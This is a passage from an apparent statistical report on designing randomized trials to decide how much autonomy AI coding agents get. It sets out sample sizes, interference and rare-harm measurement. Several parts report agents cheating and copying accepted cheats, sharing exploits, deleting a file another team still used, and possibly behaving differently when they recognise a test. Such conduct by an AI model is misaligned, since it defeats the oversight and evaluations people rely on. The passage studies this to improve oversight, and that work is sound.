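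Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A trial could therefore start every deployment with a fresh session after the week-4 decision, although that would not remove what the old session had left in the code.

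These experiments don't show how often agents imitate each other in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and none of the problems could be solved honestly. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that selection can also look like spread. In a recent incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, but they would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

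### Randomizing whole teams or organizations

The usual remedy for interference is to randomize groups large enough to contain it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants can affect one another. If four agents share a reviewer, all four should get the same autonomy level. If a central platform group reviews for ten teams, randomizing the teams separately would not be enough.

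Health researchers have already run SMARTs this way. NeCamp, Kilbourne and Almirall (2016), in *Comparing cluster-level dynamic treatment regimens using sequential, multiple assignment, randomized trials*, describe a trial of about 60 clinics that had been slow to adopt a treatment for mood disorders. The researchers randomized each clinic to phone coaching, either alone or with in-person support. Six months later, they randomized the clinics that still lagged on phone coaching alone to either continue with it or add in-person support. They judged a clinic's progress by the share of its patients who had received enough sessions, but measured the final outcome on each patient. *The economics of adaptations to evidence-based practices*, which apparently covers the same trial, reports that starting with less support and adding more as needed was the most cost-effective approach.

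*Multilevel Primary Aim Analyses of Clustered SMARTs* (Durham, Battalahalli and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial that randomized 94 high schools to different kinds of help with delivering therapy, then randomized the slower schools again after nine weeks. Although the researchers randomized schools, they measured the outcome on 169 staff. Such designs remain unusual. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* counted 74 SMARTs that randomized individuals and six that randomized groups.

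A group-level version of the example trial would need a new check at week 4. For example, a team's four agents could pass together if their pooled error rate is below 5%. Unlike under individual promotion, a reliable agent could move down because of the other three. The trial would then test a rule for promoting teams, which may suit a company that cannot supervise each agent differently.

Randomizing whole teams or organizations leaves fewer independent units than randomizing individual deployments. Four hundred deployments provide 100 independent starting assignments if they are randomized by team across 100 teams, but only 20 if they are randomized by organization across 20 organizations. If ten organizations start at level 3 and eight pass, those eight are randomized again, so that four move up and four stay. One organization with unusually good tests could decide the result of that comparison.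 Analyzing the 400 deployments as if they were independent would not recover the lost information, and it would make the result look more certain than it is.

Researchers can still randomize single deployments if they stop the deployments from affecting one another, for example by giving each its own reviewer, memory and copy of the code. This protects the comparison but changes what the trial tests. A company that will later pool its reviewers needs to know how the autonomy levels work with pooled reviewers.

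With enough organizations, the researchers could measure the interference as well as contain it by randomly assigning each organization to start none, half or all of its deployments at level 3. In the earlier example with shared reviewers, they would find that level 2 catches 70% of errors in the mixed organizations and 46% in those where every agent started at level 2.

### Model updates during the trial

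Randomizing the right group does not prevent confounding if the treatment and control groups work at different times. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment at Gap Inc., randomized pairs of employees but held the control session in the morning and the treatment session in the afternoon. Any difference between the groups could partly reflect the time of day.

With agents, a new model release can make the same problem much worse. Suppose the level has no effect, but deployments succeed 60% of the time with the old model and 75% with the new one. The trial enrols 100 deployments before the release, with 30 at level 3 and the rest at level 2, and 100 afterwards, with 70 at level 3 and the rest at level 2. The overall success rate is then 70.5% at level 3 and 64.5% at level 2. Keeping the odds of assignment constant would prevent this false difference. If the odds must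 change, the analyst can compare the levels separately before and after the release.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. They classify changes to the system during a study as a problem specific to language models, with little precedent in earlier trials. The remedies they list include fixed versions and phased rollouts. For staged autonomy, there are three main ways to handle updates:

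| Approach | What one can conclude | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | How the rules compare with that model | The company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive |
| Randomize within version periods | How the rules compare on average over the versions used, and roughly whether the answer changed | Each period has fewer deployments |
| Define the rule to include updates | How the rules compare when the company accepts new versions as they arrive | Other updates might give a different answer |

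The automated check at level 3 has to be frozen along with the main model, because it is often a model too, and a silent update to it would change level 3 but not level 2. Vaid fixed the version and settings of the OpenAI models for each experiment, which is easy in tests that need no live users. Over twelve weeks of real work, a team might have to give up a security fix or a much better model to stay on the frozen version.

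Randomizing within version periods takes care in a SMART because there are two random draws. A deployment can pass the week-4 check with the old model and be promoted just as the new one arrives. Researchers should therefore make the second draw separately for each version in use at week 4, so that the promoted deployments and those that stay include similar shares of each version. A trial that spans two versions still includes only one model change, and researchers would need to observe many more to predict how well the rules will work after the next one.

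If the rule includes updates, every arm should receive them on the same schedule. Otherwise a team that promotes its agents and installs new models early would be testing both changes at once. A company that also wants to measure the update's effect could randomly give half of the deployments at each level the new version immediately and the other half four weeks later. This separates the effect of the new model from the effects of anything else that changed that month.

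### When people refuse a level

Randomization is useful only if participants will accept either assignment. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that getting developers to do so had become a problem in its trials of AI coding tools. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second study began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who returned from the first study (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

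METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Some also failed to finish tasks for which METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

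The experiment probably understates how useful AI was, because developers withheld some tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The withheld tasks were presumably more like the ones developers expected AI to shorten substantially, but nobody observed them, so the size of the bias is unknown.

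In the example trial, developers used to auto mode might refuse to go back to approving each consequential action at level 2. The effect on the result depends on when they refuse. Suppose half the teams would accept either level, and the other half would refuse level 2. The second half does better at both levels and gains more from level 3:

| | Mean score at level 2 | Mean score at level 3 | Difference |
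|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that accept either level | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Teams that refuse level 2 | 78 | 90 | +12 |
| All teams, if nobody could refuse | 74 | 81 | +7 |
| Refusing teams never enrol | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Refusing teams leave after drawing level 2 | 70 | 81 | +11 |

If the refusing teams never enrol, the trial's result is correct but applies to a narrower population, so the company should not apply the +2 to its most enthusiastic teams. If they enrol and leave only after drawing level 2, the comparison is biased for everyone, because the level-2 group loses its stronger teams while the level-3 group keeps them.

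A cautious team might also accept level 3 but decline level 4 after its agent passes, which would leave only confident teams in the promoted group. The researchers could reduce both problems by asking teams, before the first draw, to accept every level they might reach. If a team later refuses, the researchers should still measure its week-12 outcome and count the team in its assigned group.

When outcomes are missing, the analyst can still report how much the refusals could change the result. Suppose 100 deployments are randomly assigned to level 2, 20 leave without a recorded result, and 56 of the other 80 succeed. The true success rate for all 100 is between 56%, if every missing deployment failed, and 76%, if every one succeeded. If 72 of 100 deployments at level 3 succeed, the difference could be anywhere from 4 percentage points in favour of level 2 to 16 in favour of level 3, before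 allowing for chance.

The refusal problem changes form but remains when the unit of randomization changes. METR notes that assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would reduce the selective choice of tasks, but would make developers more reluctant to join and the estimate less precise. Teams in the example trial would likewise keep one level for weeks, so they would have less chance to save particular tasks for a preferred level, but they could still do those tasks by hand or pass them to another team's agent. The researchers should therefore record all the work that each team planned at the start of each stage, including tasks that never reach its agent.

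## How many deployments a trial needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real difference between two staged autonomy rules, and a company may wrongly conclude that the looser rule is safe. The size needed depends mostly on what the trial compares. The same SMART can be large enough to choose a starting level of autonomy, too small to judge promotion, and far too small to show that looser oversight does little extra harm.

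### From a two-arm trial to a SMART

Researchers usually fix three quantities before calculating a trial's size. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, often set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size, often set at 80%. The standardized difference, d, is the gap between the two average outcomes divided by the outcome's standard deviation. If scores at week 12 have a standard deviation of 20 points, d = 0.3 is a gap of 6 points.

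In a trial that splits N deployments evenly between two arms, the difference between the averages has a variance of 4σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation. For 80% power, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level (two-sided) and the 0.84 from the power. This gives

N = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

or about 350 deployments for d = 0.3. Halving d quadruples the number.

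Comparing two embedded rules takes more deployments because each rule's average gives unequal weights to the deployments that followed it. Let q be the share that fail the week-4 check, and so have no second randomization. With even odds at both coin flips, the deployments that follow 2-up are:

| Followed 2-up | Expected number | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
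| Failed and moved down | qN/2 | 2 | qN | 2qN |
| Passed and moved up | (1 − q)N/4 | 4 | (1 − q)N | 4(1 − q)N |
| Total | | | N | 2(2 − q)N |

The variance of a weighted average is σ² times the sum of squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of weights. Here that is 2(2 − q)σ²/N. A rule that starts at level 3 uses entirely different deployments, so the two variances add up to 4(2 − q)σ²/N. The trial's size is therefore

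N = 4(2 − q)(z for significance + z for power)² / d².

With q = 0.4 and d = 0.3, N is about 560. *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens* (Seewald, Kidwell and colleagues, 2018) gives 559 for the same inputs. Here q is the share of deployments that fail, whereas in that paper it is the share of patients who respond, because its trials randomize the non-responders again. If the two starting levels have different failure rates, q is their average. With 40% failing at level 2 and 20% at level 3, the trial needs about 590 deployments.

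Of the 560 deployments, 280 start at level 2. Of these, 112 fail and 168 pass, and 84 of those that pass move up. The 112 that fail and the 84 that move up all follow 2-up, for a total of 196. Because these deployments are weighted unequally, their average is only as precise as a simple average of 175, the size of one arm in the 350-deployment trial.

### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes even odds at both randomizations. *Optimal allocation to treatments in a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Morciano and Moerbeek, 2021) gives a version for other odds. If a cautious company promoted only one in three passing deployments, comparing 2-up with 3-up would take about 770 deployments instead of 560, because a smaller share would follow either rule to the end.

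The formula also assumes that outcomes vary about equally around the rule's average whether deployments fail or pass. NeCamp and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the units randomized again vary around that average no more than all units do. Promotion could violate even this assumption if more freedom produces both excellent results and disasters. Suppose deployments that fail average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while those that pass and move up average 80 with a standard deviation of 30. If both rules had this pattern, the trial would need about 620 deployments. When Seewald and colleagues simulated moderate violations with d = 0.3, power fell from the intended 80% to between 77% and 79%, a much smaller effect than a wrong guess about d would have.

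With the invented success rates used earlier, 74% of deployments succeed under 2-up, 66% under 3-stay and 54% under 3-up. A trial with 400 deployments would have about 92% power to distinguish 2-up from 3-up, but only about 29% to distinguish 2-up from the runner-up, 3-stay. Reaching 80% power for that comparison would take about 1,600 deployments.

### Other comparisons in the same trial

| Comparison, each for d = 0.3 with q = 0.4 | Deployments |
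|---|---|
| Starting at level 2 or level 3, whatever follows | 350 |
| Two rules with different starting levels | 560 |
| Moving up or staying after a pass, both starting levels pooled | 580 |
| Moving up or staying after a pass, one starting level only | 1,160 |
| Whether the effect of moving up differs between starting levels | 2,330 |

The comparison of starting levels uses every deployment and involves only one randomization, so the ordinary sample-size formula applies. Only passing deployments count toward estimating the effect of promotion. The trial needs 350 of them, so if 60% pass, it must enrol about 580 deployments. To estimate the effect for one starting level alone, it must enrol twice as many, since half the deployments begin at the other level.

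Pooling the two starting levels requires fewer deployments, but it can hide opposite effects, as it did in the earlier example. A company that suspects opposite effects should plan for 1,160 deployments. Showing that the two effects differ takes four times as many deployments as the pooled comparison, because each effect is estimated from half the data and the difference between them includes the uncertainty in both.

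Detecting a given difference between two rules takes fewer deployments when the rules have the same start. Suppose 60% of deployments pass at level 2, and promotion raises their scores by half a standard deviation. Then 2-up beats 2-stay by 0.3 standard deviations overall. Detecting this takes about 420 deployments, compared with 560 for an equal gap between rules with different starts. Fewer are needed because the deployments that fail at level 2 belong to both rules, so their results cancel out of the comparison.

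*SMARTAR*, a guide to software for these trials (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), applies the Bonferroni correction when researchers test every pair of rules. The example trial's four rules form six pairs, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.83% and raises the number of deployments needed from 560 to about 860 for rules that start differently. With eight rules and 28 pairs, the threshold is 0.18%. A global test of whether the rules differ at all avoids this correction but does not identify the best rule. Naming one important comparison in advance requires fewer deployments than testing every pair.

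### The price of randomizing teams

If deployments share reviewers or code, the researchers may have to randomize whole teams or organizations. The required number then grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of deployments in each group. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. If teams differ greatly from each other but a team's own deployments all do about equally well, the ICC is high and each extra deployment in a team adds little information.

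The table multiplies the 560 by this factor, with an ICC of 0.1.

| Unit randomized | Deployments per unit | Factor | Units | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1 | 1 | 560 | 560 |
| Team | 4 | 1.3 | 182 | 728 |
| Small organization | 20 | 2.9 | 81 | 1,620 |
| Large organization | 100 | 10.9 | 61 | 6,100 |

Adding deployments to each organization soon adds little statistical power. At this ICC, the trial needs at least 56 organizations, however many agents each one runs. Few companies could recruit that many, so a trial that randomizes organizations can usually detect only large differences.

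The number of deployments a trial needs depends heavily on the ICC, and nobody seems to have published one for agent deployments. In their trial of mental health clinics, NeCamp and colleagues expected an ICC of 0.01 for patients' quality of life. They calculated that 60 clinics with ten patients each would let the trial detect a difference as small as d = 0.28. If the ICC had been 0.1, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.37. Agents that share a codebase, a reviewer and a set of instructions probably resemble each other more than patients who share a clinic.

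Information from before the trial can recover some of the loss. NeCamp and colleagues show how to include one characteristic of each group, such as a team's past defect rate. If r is the correlation between that characteristic and the outcome, their formula reduces the factor by m × r². With r = 0.2, the trial needs 160 teams instead of 182, or 59 small organizations instead of 81. The reduction is proportionally greater for larger groups because the characteristic explains some of the differences between groups, which make large groups inefficient.

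Seewald and colleagues further reduce the required number of deployments for trials that measure the same outcome at the start, just before the second randomization and at the end. If every pair of these measurements has the same correlation ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.6, a trial of 560 individually randomized deployments shrinks to about 360. This assumes that the first measurement predicts the last one as well as the middle one does. In their simulations, trials sized this way had only about 70% power when the correlation weakened over time. An agent's early scores might quickly lose their predictive value if its vendor releases a new model, so it would be safer to plan for 560 deployments, even if the trial then turns out more precise than it needs to be.

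### Showing that less oversight is not much worse

If level 3 saves reviewers many hours, a company may accept the looser rule even if its results are no better, as long as level 3 causes little extra harm. A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the extra harm is small. Suppose 2% of deployments cause serious harm under both rules, and a trial compares the rules in 560 deployments. The 95% interval for the difference would extend almost 3 percentage points in each direction, so the trial could not rule out a rise in the rate of serious harm from 2% to nearly 5%.

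A non-inferiority test instead begins from the hypothesis that the looser rule increases harm by at least the margin, and the trial has to rule this out. In practice, the upper end of the 95% interval for the extra harm must fall below the margin. The number of deployments is

N = 4(2 − q) × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (θ − δ)²,

where p is the harm rate, θ is the margin and δ is the true extra harm under the looser rule. If both rules cause harm in 2% of deployments and the margin is one percentage point, comparing two embedded rules takes about 9,850 deployments. An ordinary two-arm trial, which does not need the factor 2 − q, takes about 6,150. Ghosh and colleagues use a less strict one-sided 5% test, which would lower the numbers to about 7,760 and 4,850. It would also double the chance of accepting a rule whose extra harm is exactly at the margin, from 2.5% to 5%.

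Even a small real difference between the rules greatly changes how many deployments the trial needs. If the looser rule causes harm in 2.5% of deployments instead of 2%, that difference uses up half the margin, and the comparison of embedded rules needs about 44,000 deployments. If the looser rule causes harm in only 1.5%, about 3,800 are enough. A company that believes its automated check is better than its reviewers therefore has a practical reason to test that belief, since the trial will be much smaller if the company is right.

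### Justifying the margin

Ghosh and colleagues call the choice of margin the most critical and challenging step in a non-inferiority test. For weight loss, they set the margin at half the difference found in earlier research. A trial of agents could likewise allow the looser rule to lose at most half of the benefit of human approval, measured as the harm it prevents.

Suppose harm occurs in 2% of deployments with approval at level 2. If reviewers stop 70% of the actions that would cause harm, the rate without reviewers would be about 6.7%. Reviewers would then reduce the rate by 4.7 percentage points, and a margin of half that benefit would be 2.3 points. The trial would need about 1,800 deployments. But if reviewers stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the rate without reviewers would be 2.3%. The margin would then be 0.16 points, and the trial would need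 almost 400,000 deployments.

If a company in the second position used a one-point margin, Level 3 could pass the test with a harm rate just under 3%, which is worse than having no reviewers. Researchers should measure how well the existing oversight works, for example with planted errors, before they set out to show that the new rule is "not much worse". If the existing oversight prevents almost nothing, the company would learn more by testing whether better oversight reduces harm.

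A company can also base the margin on what it gains from the looser rule. If the rule saves 20 hours of review per deployment and a serious defect takes 1,000 hours to repair, the saving offsets at most two extra defects per 100 deployments. A margin of one percentage point would leave the company with at least half the saving. This reasoning works for defects that the company repairs itself, but it is a poor justification when customers suffer the harm, because they do not get the saved hours.

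### A formula that depends on where zero is

Researchers who plan such a trial from the variance formula that Ghosh and colleagues print could get a size that is far too large. Let μ_F be the average outcome of deployments that fail, μ_P the average of those that pass and follow the rule, and σ² the variance within each of these groups. In the notation used here, their variance for a rule's average is

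[2(2 − q)σ² + q(2 − q)μ_F² + (3 − 2q − q²)μ_P² − 2q(1 − q)μ_F μ_P] / N.

Because of the squared averages, adding 100 points to every score greatly increases this variance, even though the shift should not affect how precisely a trial estimates a rule's average.

With q = 0.4, average scores of 50 for failing deployments and 80 for passing ones, and a standard deviation of 20 within each group, the printed formula gives a variance of 14,016/N. If the rule's average of 68 is first subtracted from every score, the formula gives 1,885/N. To detect a 6-point difference between two rules, a trial would need about 6,100 deployments if both rules had the first variance and about 820 if both had the second.

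The discrepancy arises because Ghosh and colleagues' formula for a rule's average divides by the sum of the weights, but their derivation of its variance replaces that sum with N. The sum varies by chance with the number of deployments that follow the rule, and dividing by it cancels most of the effect of that variation. Dividing by N leaves the effect in, and the effect is larger the further the outcomes are from zero.

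The formulas of Seewald and colleagues and of NeCamp and colleagues contain no squared averages. Morciano and Moerbeek keep the sum of the weights in the denominator and also get a variance without squared averages. When both averages are zero, the printed formula reduces to the same 2(2 − q)σ²/N. Ghosh and colleagues' simulated trials reached about their intended 80% power, so the formula may match how those simulations computed the averages.

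For a rare harm, the error can be very small or very large, depending on how outcomes are scored. In the trial with 2% harm and a one-point margin, scoring each harmful deployment as 1 and each harmless one as 0 gives about 10,000 deployments, close to the correct 9,850. Reversing the scores gives about 340,000. Researchers can check any SMART sample-size program for this problem by adding a constant to every expected outcome and seeing whether the sample size changes.

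### Base rates differ between models

The 2% harm rate is only an assumption, and a rate borrowed from another model could be badly wrong. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

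Suppose a trial gave each deployment one such task and counted cheating as the harm. The number of deployments for the non-inferiority comparison of two embedded rules would depend on both the model and the type of margin:

| Model | Cheating rate | Margin of one percentage point | Margin of half the model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4,000 | 24,900 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 37,000 | 2,300 |
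| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 117,000 | 120 |

A one-point margin would let GPT-6.2 Astra cheat more than twice as often as before, but would be a trivial change for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A proportional margin treats the models more evenly, but makes the most reliable one the hardest to test. Much rarer harms need other methods, because no realistic number of deployments would be enough to measure them.

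Even Gray Swan's rates are too uncertain to use directly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. If that amounted to 250 runs per model, the 0.8% rate would come from two runs, and the true rate in those scenarios could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.9%. The scenarios were also built to offer chances to cheat, and a company's normal work may offer fewer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

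Cheating rates also differ between tests. In cybersecurity exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models another set of cybersecurity tasks and changed only the instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions.

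A company should therefore measure the base rate with its own model, instructions and type of work before it fixes the trial's size. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one point takes about 750 independent tasks, which is far less trouble than discovering midway that a trial is several times too small. The same pilot can estimate how many deployments will pass the check. A more reliable model lowers q, which increases the number of deployments needed. If 90% passed instead of 60%, comparing two rules with different starts at d = 0.3 would take about 660 deployments instead of 560.

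### How large published SMARTs are

Most of these sample sizes are much larger than those of the trials health researchers run. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, published in November 2025, examined 80 SMARTs, 35 of them complete. The completed trials had a median of 360 participants. The middle half had between 160 and 491, and the largest had 2,876.

The median of 360 participants is almost exactly what a comparison of two starting treatments needs at d = 0.3, which fits the aims that researchers chose. In 65 of the 80 trials, the primary aim was to compare the options at one stage, usually the first. Only 14 trials made embedded rules a primary aim, and three of those were complete. With 360 participants and q = 0.4, a comparison of two embedded rules could detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more.

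A company could copy this approach by enrolling enough deployments to compare starting levels and treating the comparison of whole rules as exploratory. That would be reasonable if it were mainly unsure which starting level to use. If it mainly wanted to know when to promote its agents, it would be running a SMART with too few deployments to find out.

The review also found that a typical completed trial lost 17.5% of its participants in the second stage. With the same losses, a trial would need to enrol about 680 deployments to finish with 560. Logs may make deployments easier to follow than patients, but a team that abandons its agent in week 6 may leave no week-12 outcome to measure. Enrolling more deployments restores the lost precision but does not correct the bias that arises if the teams that leave differ from those that stay.

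### Choosing the best rule without proving it

Researchers can also choose a trial's size without relying on significance tests. In *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences*, Yan, Matchar and colleagues (2021) simulated trials that simply pick the rule with the best average result. The simulated patients had diabetes and were starting insulin, with help from either a nurse by telephone or a phone app. After six weeks, those whose long-term blood sugar had improved too little either switched to the other kind of help or received both.

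In one comparison, a SMART needed 500 patients to pick the best rule about 70% of the time, while a four-arm trial that assigned each patient a complete rule at the start needed 1,700. With 100 patients, the SMART picked the best rule 48.7% of the time and the four-arm trial 43.4%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

The gap at 70% is large because the two analyses used responders differently. The best rule and its closest rival both started with the nurse and differed only for patients who responded poorly. The SMART analysis used the same responders for both rules, so they cancelled out of the comparison. The four-arm analysis used separate responders in each arm, which added noise. Under the simulation's assumptions, about 71% of patients who started with the nurse would respond. Cancelling them should reduce the required number by a factor of about 3.5, close to the simulated 3.4.

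The advantage therefore came more from the analysis than from the second randomization. Combining the responders from the two nurse arms of the four-arm trial would have given the same precision, since both groups received identical treatment. In the agent trial, the deployments that fail correspond to the responders. If 40% fail, four separately analysed arms would need about 1.7 times as many deployments as the SMART to distinguish 2-up from 2-stay.

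The 500 and 1,700 also depend on some rough inputs. Yan and colleagues based the simulated patients on 63 people in a pilot study. They assumed 69% would be receptive to the nurse and 51% to the app, because a survey of British smartphone users found that 69% made weekly voice calls and 51% had downloaded more than five apps. They counted patients as responding if their blood sugar measure fell by at least half a percentage point. Changing any input that affects the response rate would change the ratio between the two designs.

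Picking the better of two rules can require far fewer deployments than proving that it is better. In the example trial with 400 deployments, 2-up has only a 29% chance of beating 3-stay by a statistically significant amount, but about a 92% chance of having the higher average. A company that must choose a rule could reasonably act on that ranking if both rules are acceptably safe. The ranking would be much less useful for deciding whether the looser rule is safe enough to use.

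## Rare serious harms and rules for stopping

A trial with 560 deployments can detect a moderate difference in how much useful work two staged rules produce, but it provides almost no information about disasters. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 destroys a customer database and its backups. There is about a 95% chance that no such loss would occur during the trial. Even at ten times that rate, the chance would be 57%.

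### What zero events can rule out

If nothing goes wrong in n independent deployments, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit for the harm rate at about 3/n. To derive it, let p be the chance that one deployment causes serious harm. The chance that all n avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If no event occurs in n deployments, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 deployments without an event, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore still plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that researchers can also choose another confidence level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

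The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies can overstate how common a side effect is when they use the rule to assign it a frequency. In the 400-deployment version of the example trial, 80 deployments reach level 4 and 260 spend some time at level 3. If none caused a disaster, the limits would be 3.7% for level 4 and 1.2% for level 3. Level 4's limit would be higher only because fewer deployments reached that level.

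A count of zero harms also depends on how thoroughly the team looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a team notices only half of its serious harms, the upper limit on the true harm rate is twice as high. This matters most at level 4, where the agent reports its own actions. The deployments may also not be independent. If 3,000 deployments belong to 100 companies, and a fault would affect all of a company's agents at once, the evidence is closer to zero events in 100 than to zero in 3,000.

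The limit for an embedded rule is also higher than a simple count of the deployments that followed it would suggest. Of the 400 deployments, 120 follow 3-up, which would give a limit of 3/120, or 2.5%. But only 80 of those reach level 4, because the trial promotes only half of the deployments that pass at level 3. Under 3-up, every deployment that passes would be promoted, which is 80% of those that start at level 3. If all the danger is at level 4, the harm rate under 3-up could therefore be as high as 0.8 × 3/80, or 3%. With even odds at both randomizations, the limit for an embedded rule is 12/N, where N is the size of the whole trial. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 12,000 deployments without an event, compared with 6,000 in a two-arm trial.

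The rule of three doesn't help if some harm would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. The researchers expected a few liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group. Companies also lose data for reasons unrelated to agents, so a trial of oversight has to compare rates of data loss between groups.

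That comparison takes far more deployments. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 deployments, and the non-inferiority margin would allow the rate to double. The margin is then 0.0001, and a two-arm trial with 80% power needs

N = 4 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0001² ≈ 314,000.

Comparing two embedded rules when 40% of deployments fail the week-4 check multiplies the required sample size by 1.6, to about 500,000. Both sample sizes are rough because the formula assumes event counts follow a bell curve, but the two-arm trial would have only about 16 harmful deployments in each arm on average, and counts that small are noticeably skewed. A large AI vendor might have enough users for such a trial, but no ordinary company could run it.

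### Near misses and planted hazards

Because serious harms are rare, researchers have to measure a more common outcome instead. This substitute is useful only if changing the level of oversight moves it in the same direction as serious harm.

Near misses are dangerous actions that a person or program stopped in time. They can be used to estimate harm if every level of autonomy stops the same share of dangerous actions, but the levels stop different shares. Suppose agents attempt a disastrous action in 2% of deployments at both level 2 and level 3. Reviewers at level 2 stop 90% of these actions, and the automated check at level 3 stops 99%. Level 3 then has more near misses than level 2 (1.98% of deployments versus 1.8%), even though fewer disastrous actions get through (0.02% versus 0.2%).

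| Share of deployments with | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous attempt | 2% | 2% |
| A near miss | 1.8% | 1.98% |
| Actual harm | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Level 3 has slightly more near misses but a tenth of the harm. Researchers should therefore count all dangerous attempts, including those that nobody stopped, and separately measure the share stopped at each level.

Planted hazards, like those in Anthropic's planted-command study, can supply the second measurement. About 100 planted hazards at each level, each sent to a different team, would be enough to distinguish a 90% stopping rate from 99%. Detecting the resulting difference in actual harm would take about 10,600 deployments.

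This works only if people and programs stop real dangers about as often as planted ones. A planted command may look out of place, whereas a real mistake often follows an hour of sensible work and comes with a plausible explanation. Reviewers may also learn what the planted commands look like. Planted hazards measure only the oversight, not whether agents attempt more dangerous actions when given more freedom. At level 4, planted hazards can test only whether the permissions block the action and whether the agent reports it.

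### Severity scores and simulated environments

A severity score counts every incident, however small, but it relies on serious incidents rising and falling with minor ones. Suppose level 2 produces 1,000 incidents of severity 2 and one of severity 10 in every 10,000 deployments, while level 3 produces 500 of severity 2 and five of severity 10. The total score falls from 2,010 to 1,050, although incidents of severity 10 have become five times as common. An automated check could easily have this effect if it detects routine mistakes but not unusual ones.

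The company could give disasters a more realistic weight, for example by counting each one as 1,000 minor incidents. The totals would then be 2,000 for level 2 and 5,500 for level 3, which puts the levels in the right order. But the result would depend on a handful of disasters, so the trial would again need a huge number of deployments. Severity scores help compare common harms, but they cannot make up for the lack of data on rare ones.

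Researchers can run an agent thousands of times in a simulated environment, where deleting a copy of the company's database harms no one. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent runs without a disaster put the simulated rate below 1 in 10,000. The same limit applies to real work only if the simulation includes the situations that lead to real disasters, in realistic proportions, and the agent behaves as it would in real work. Engineers can simulate only the situations they think of, and an agent may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation as a test. The o3 experiment described earlier illustrates this second risk.

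The most useful combined measure is probably the rate of dangerous attempts in real work multiplied by the share of planted hazards that get through. Researchers can check both the rate and the share against logs and independent audits. The result would cover only the kinds of danger that the auditors can recognize and the researchers thought to plant.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Researchers should check results during a trial so they can find out early if a level of autonomy is dangerous. But each check is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, which covers comparisons of two product versions, testing at the usual 5% threshold each time raised the false alarm rate above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four.

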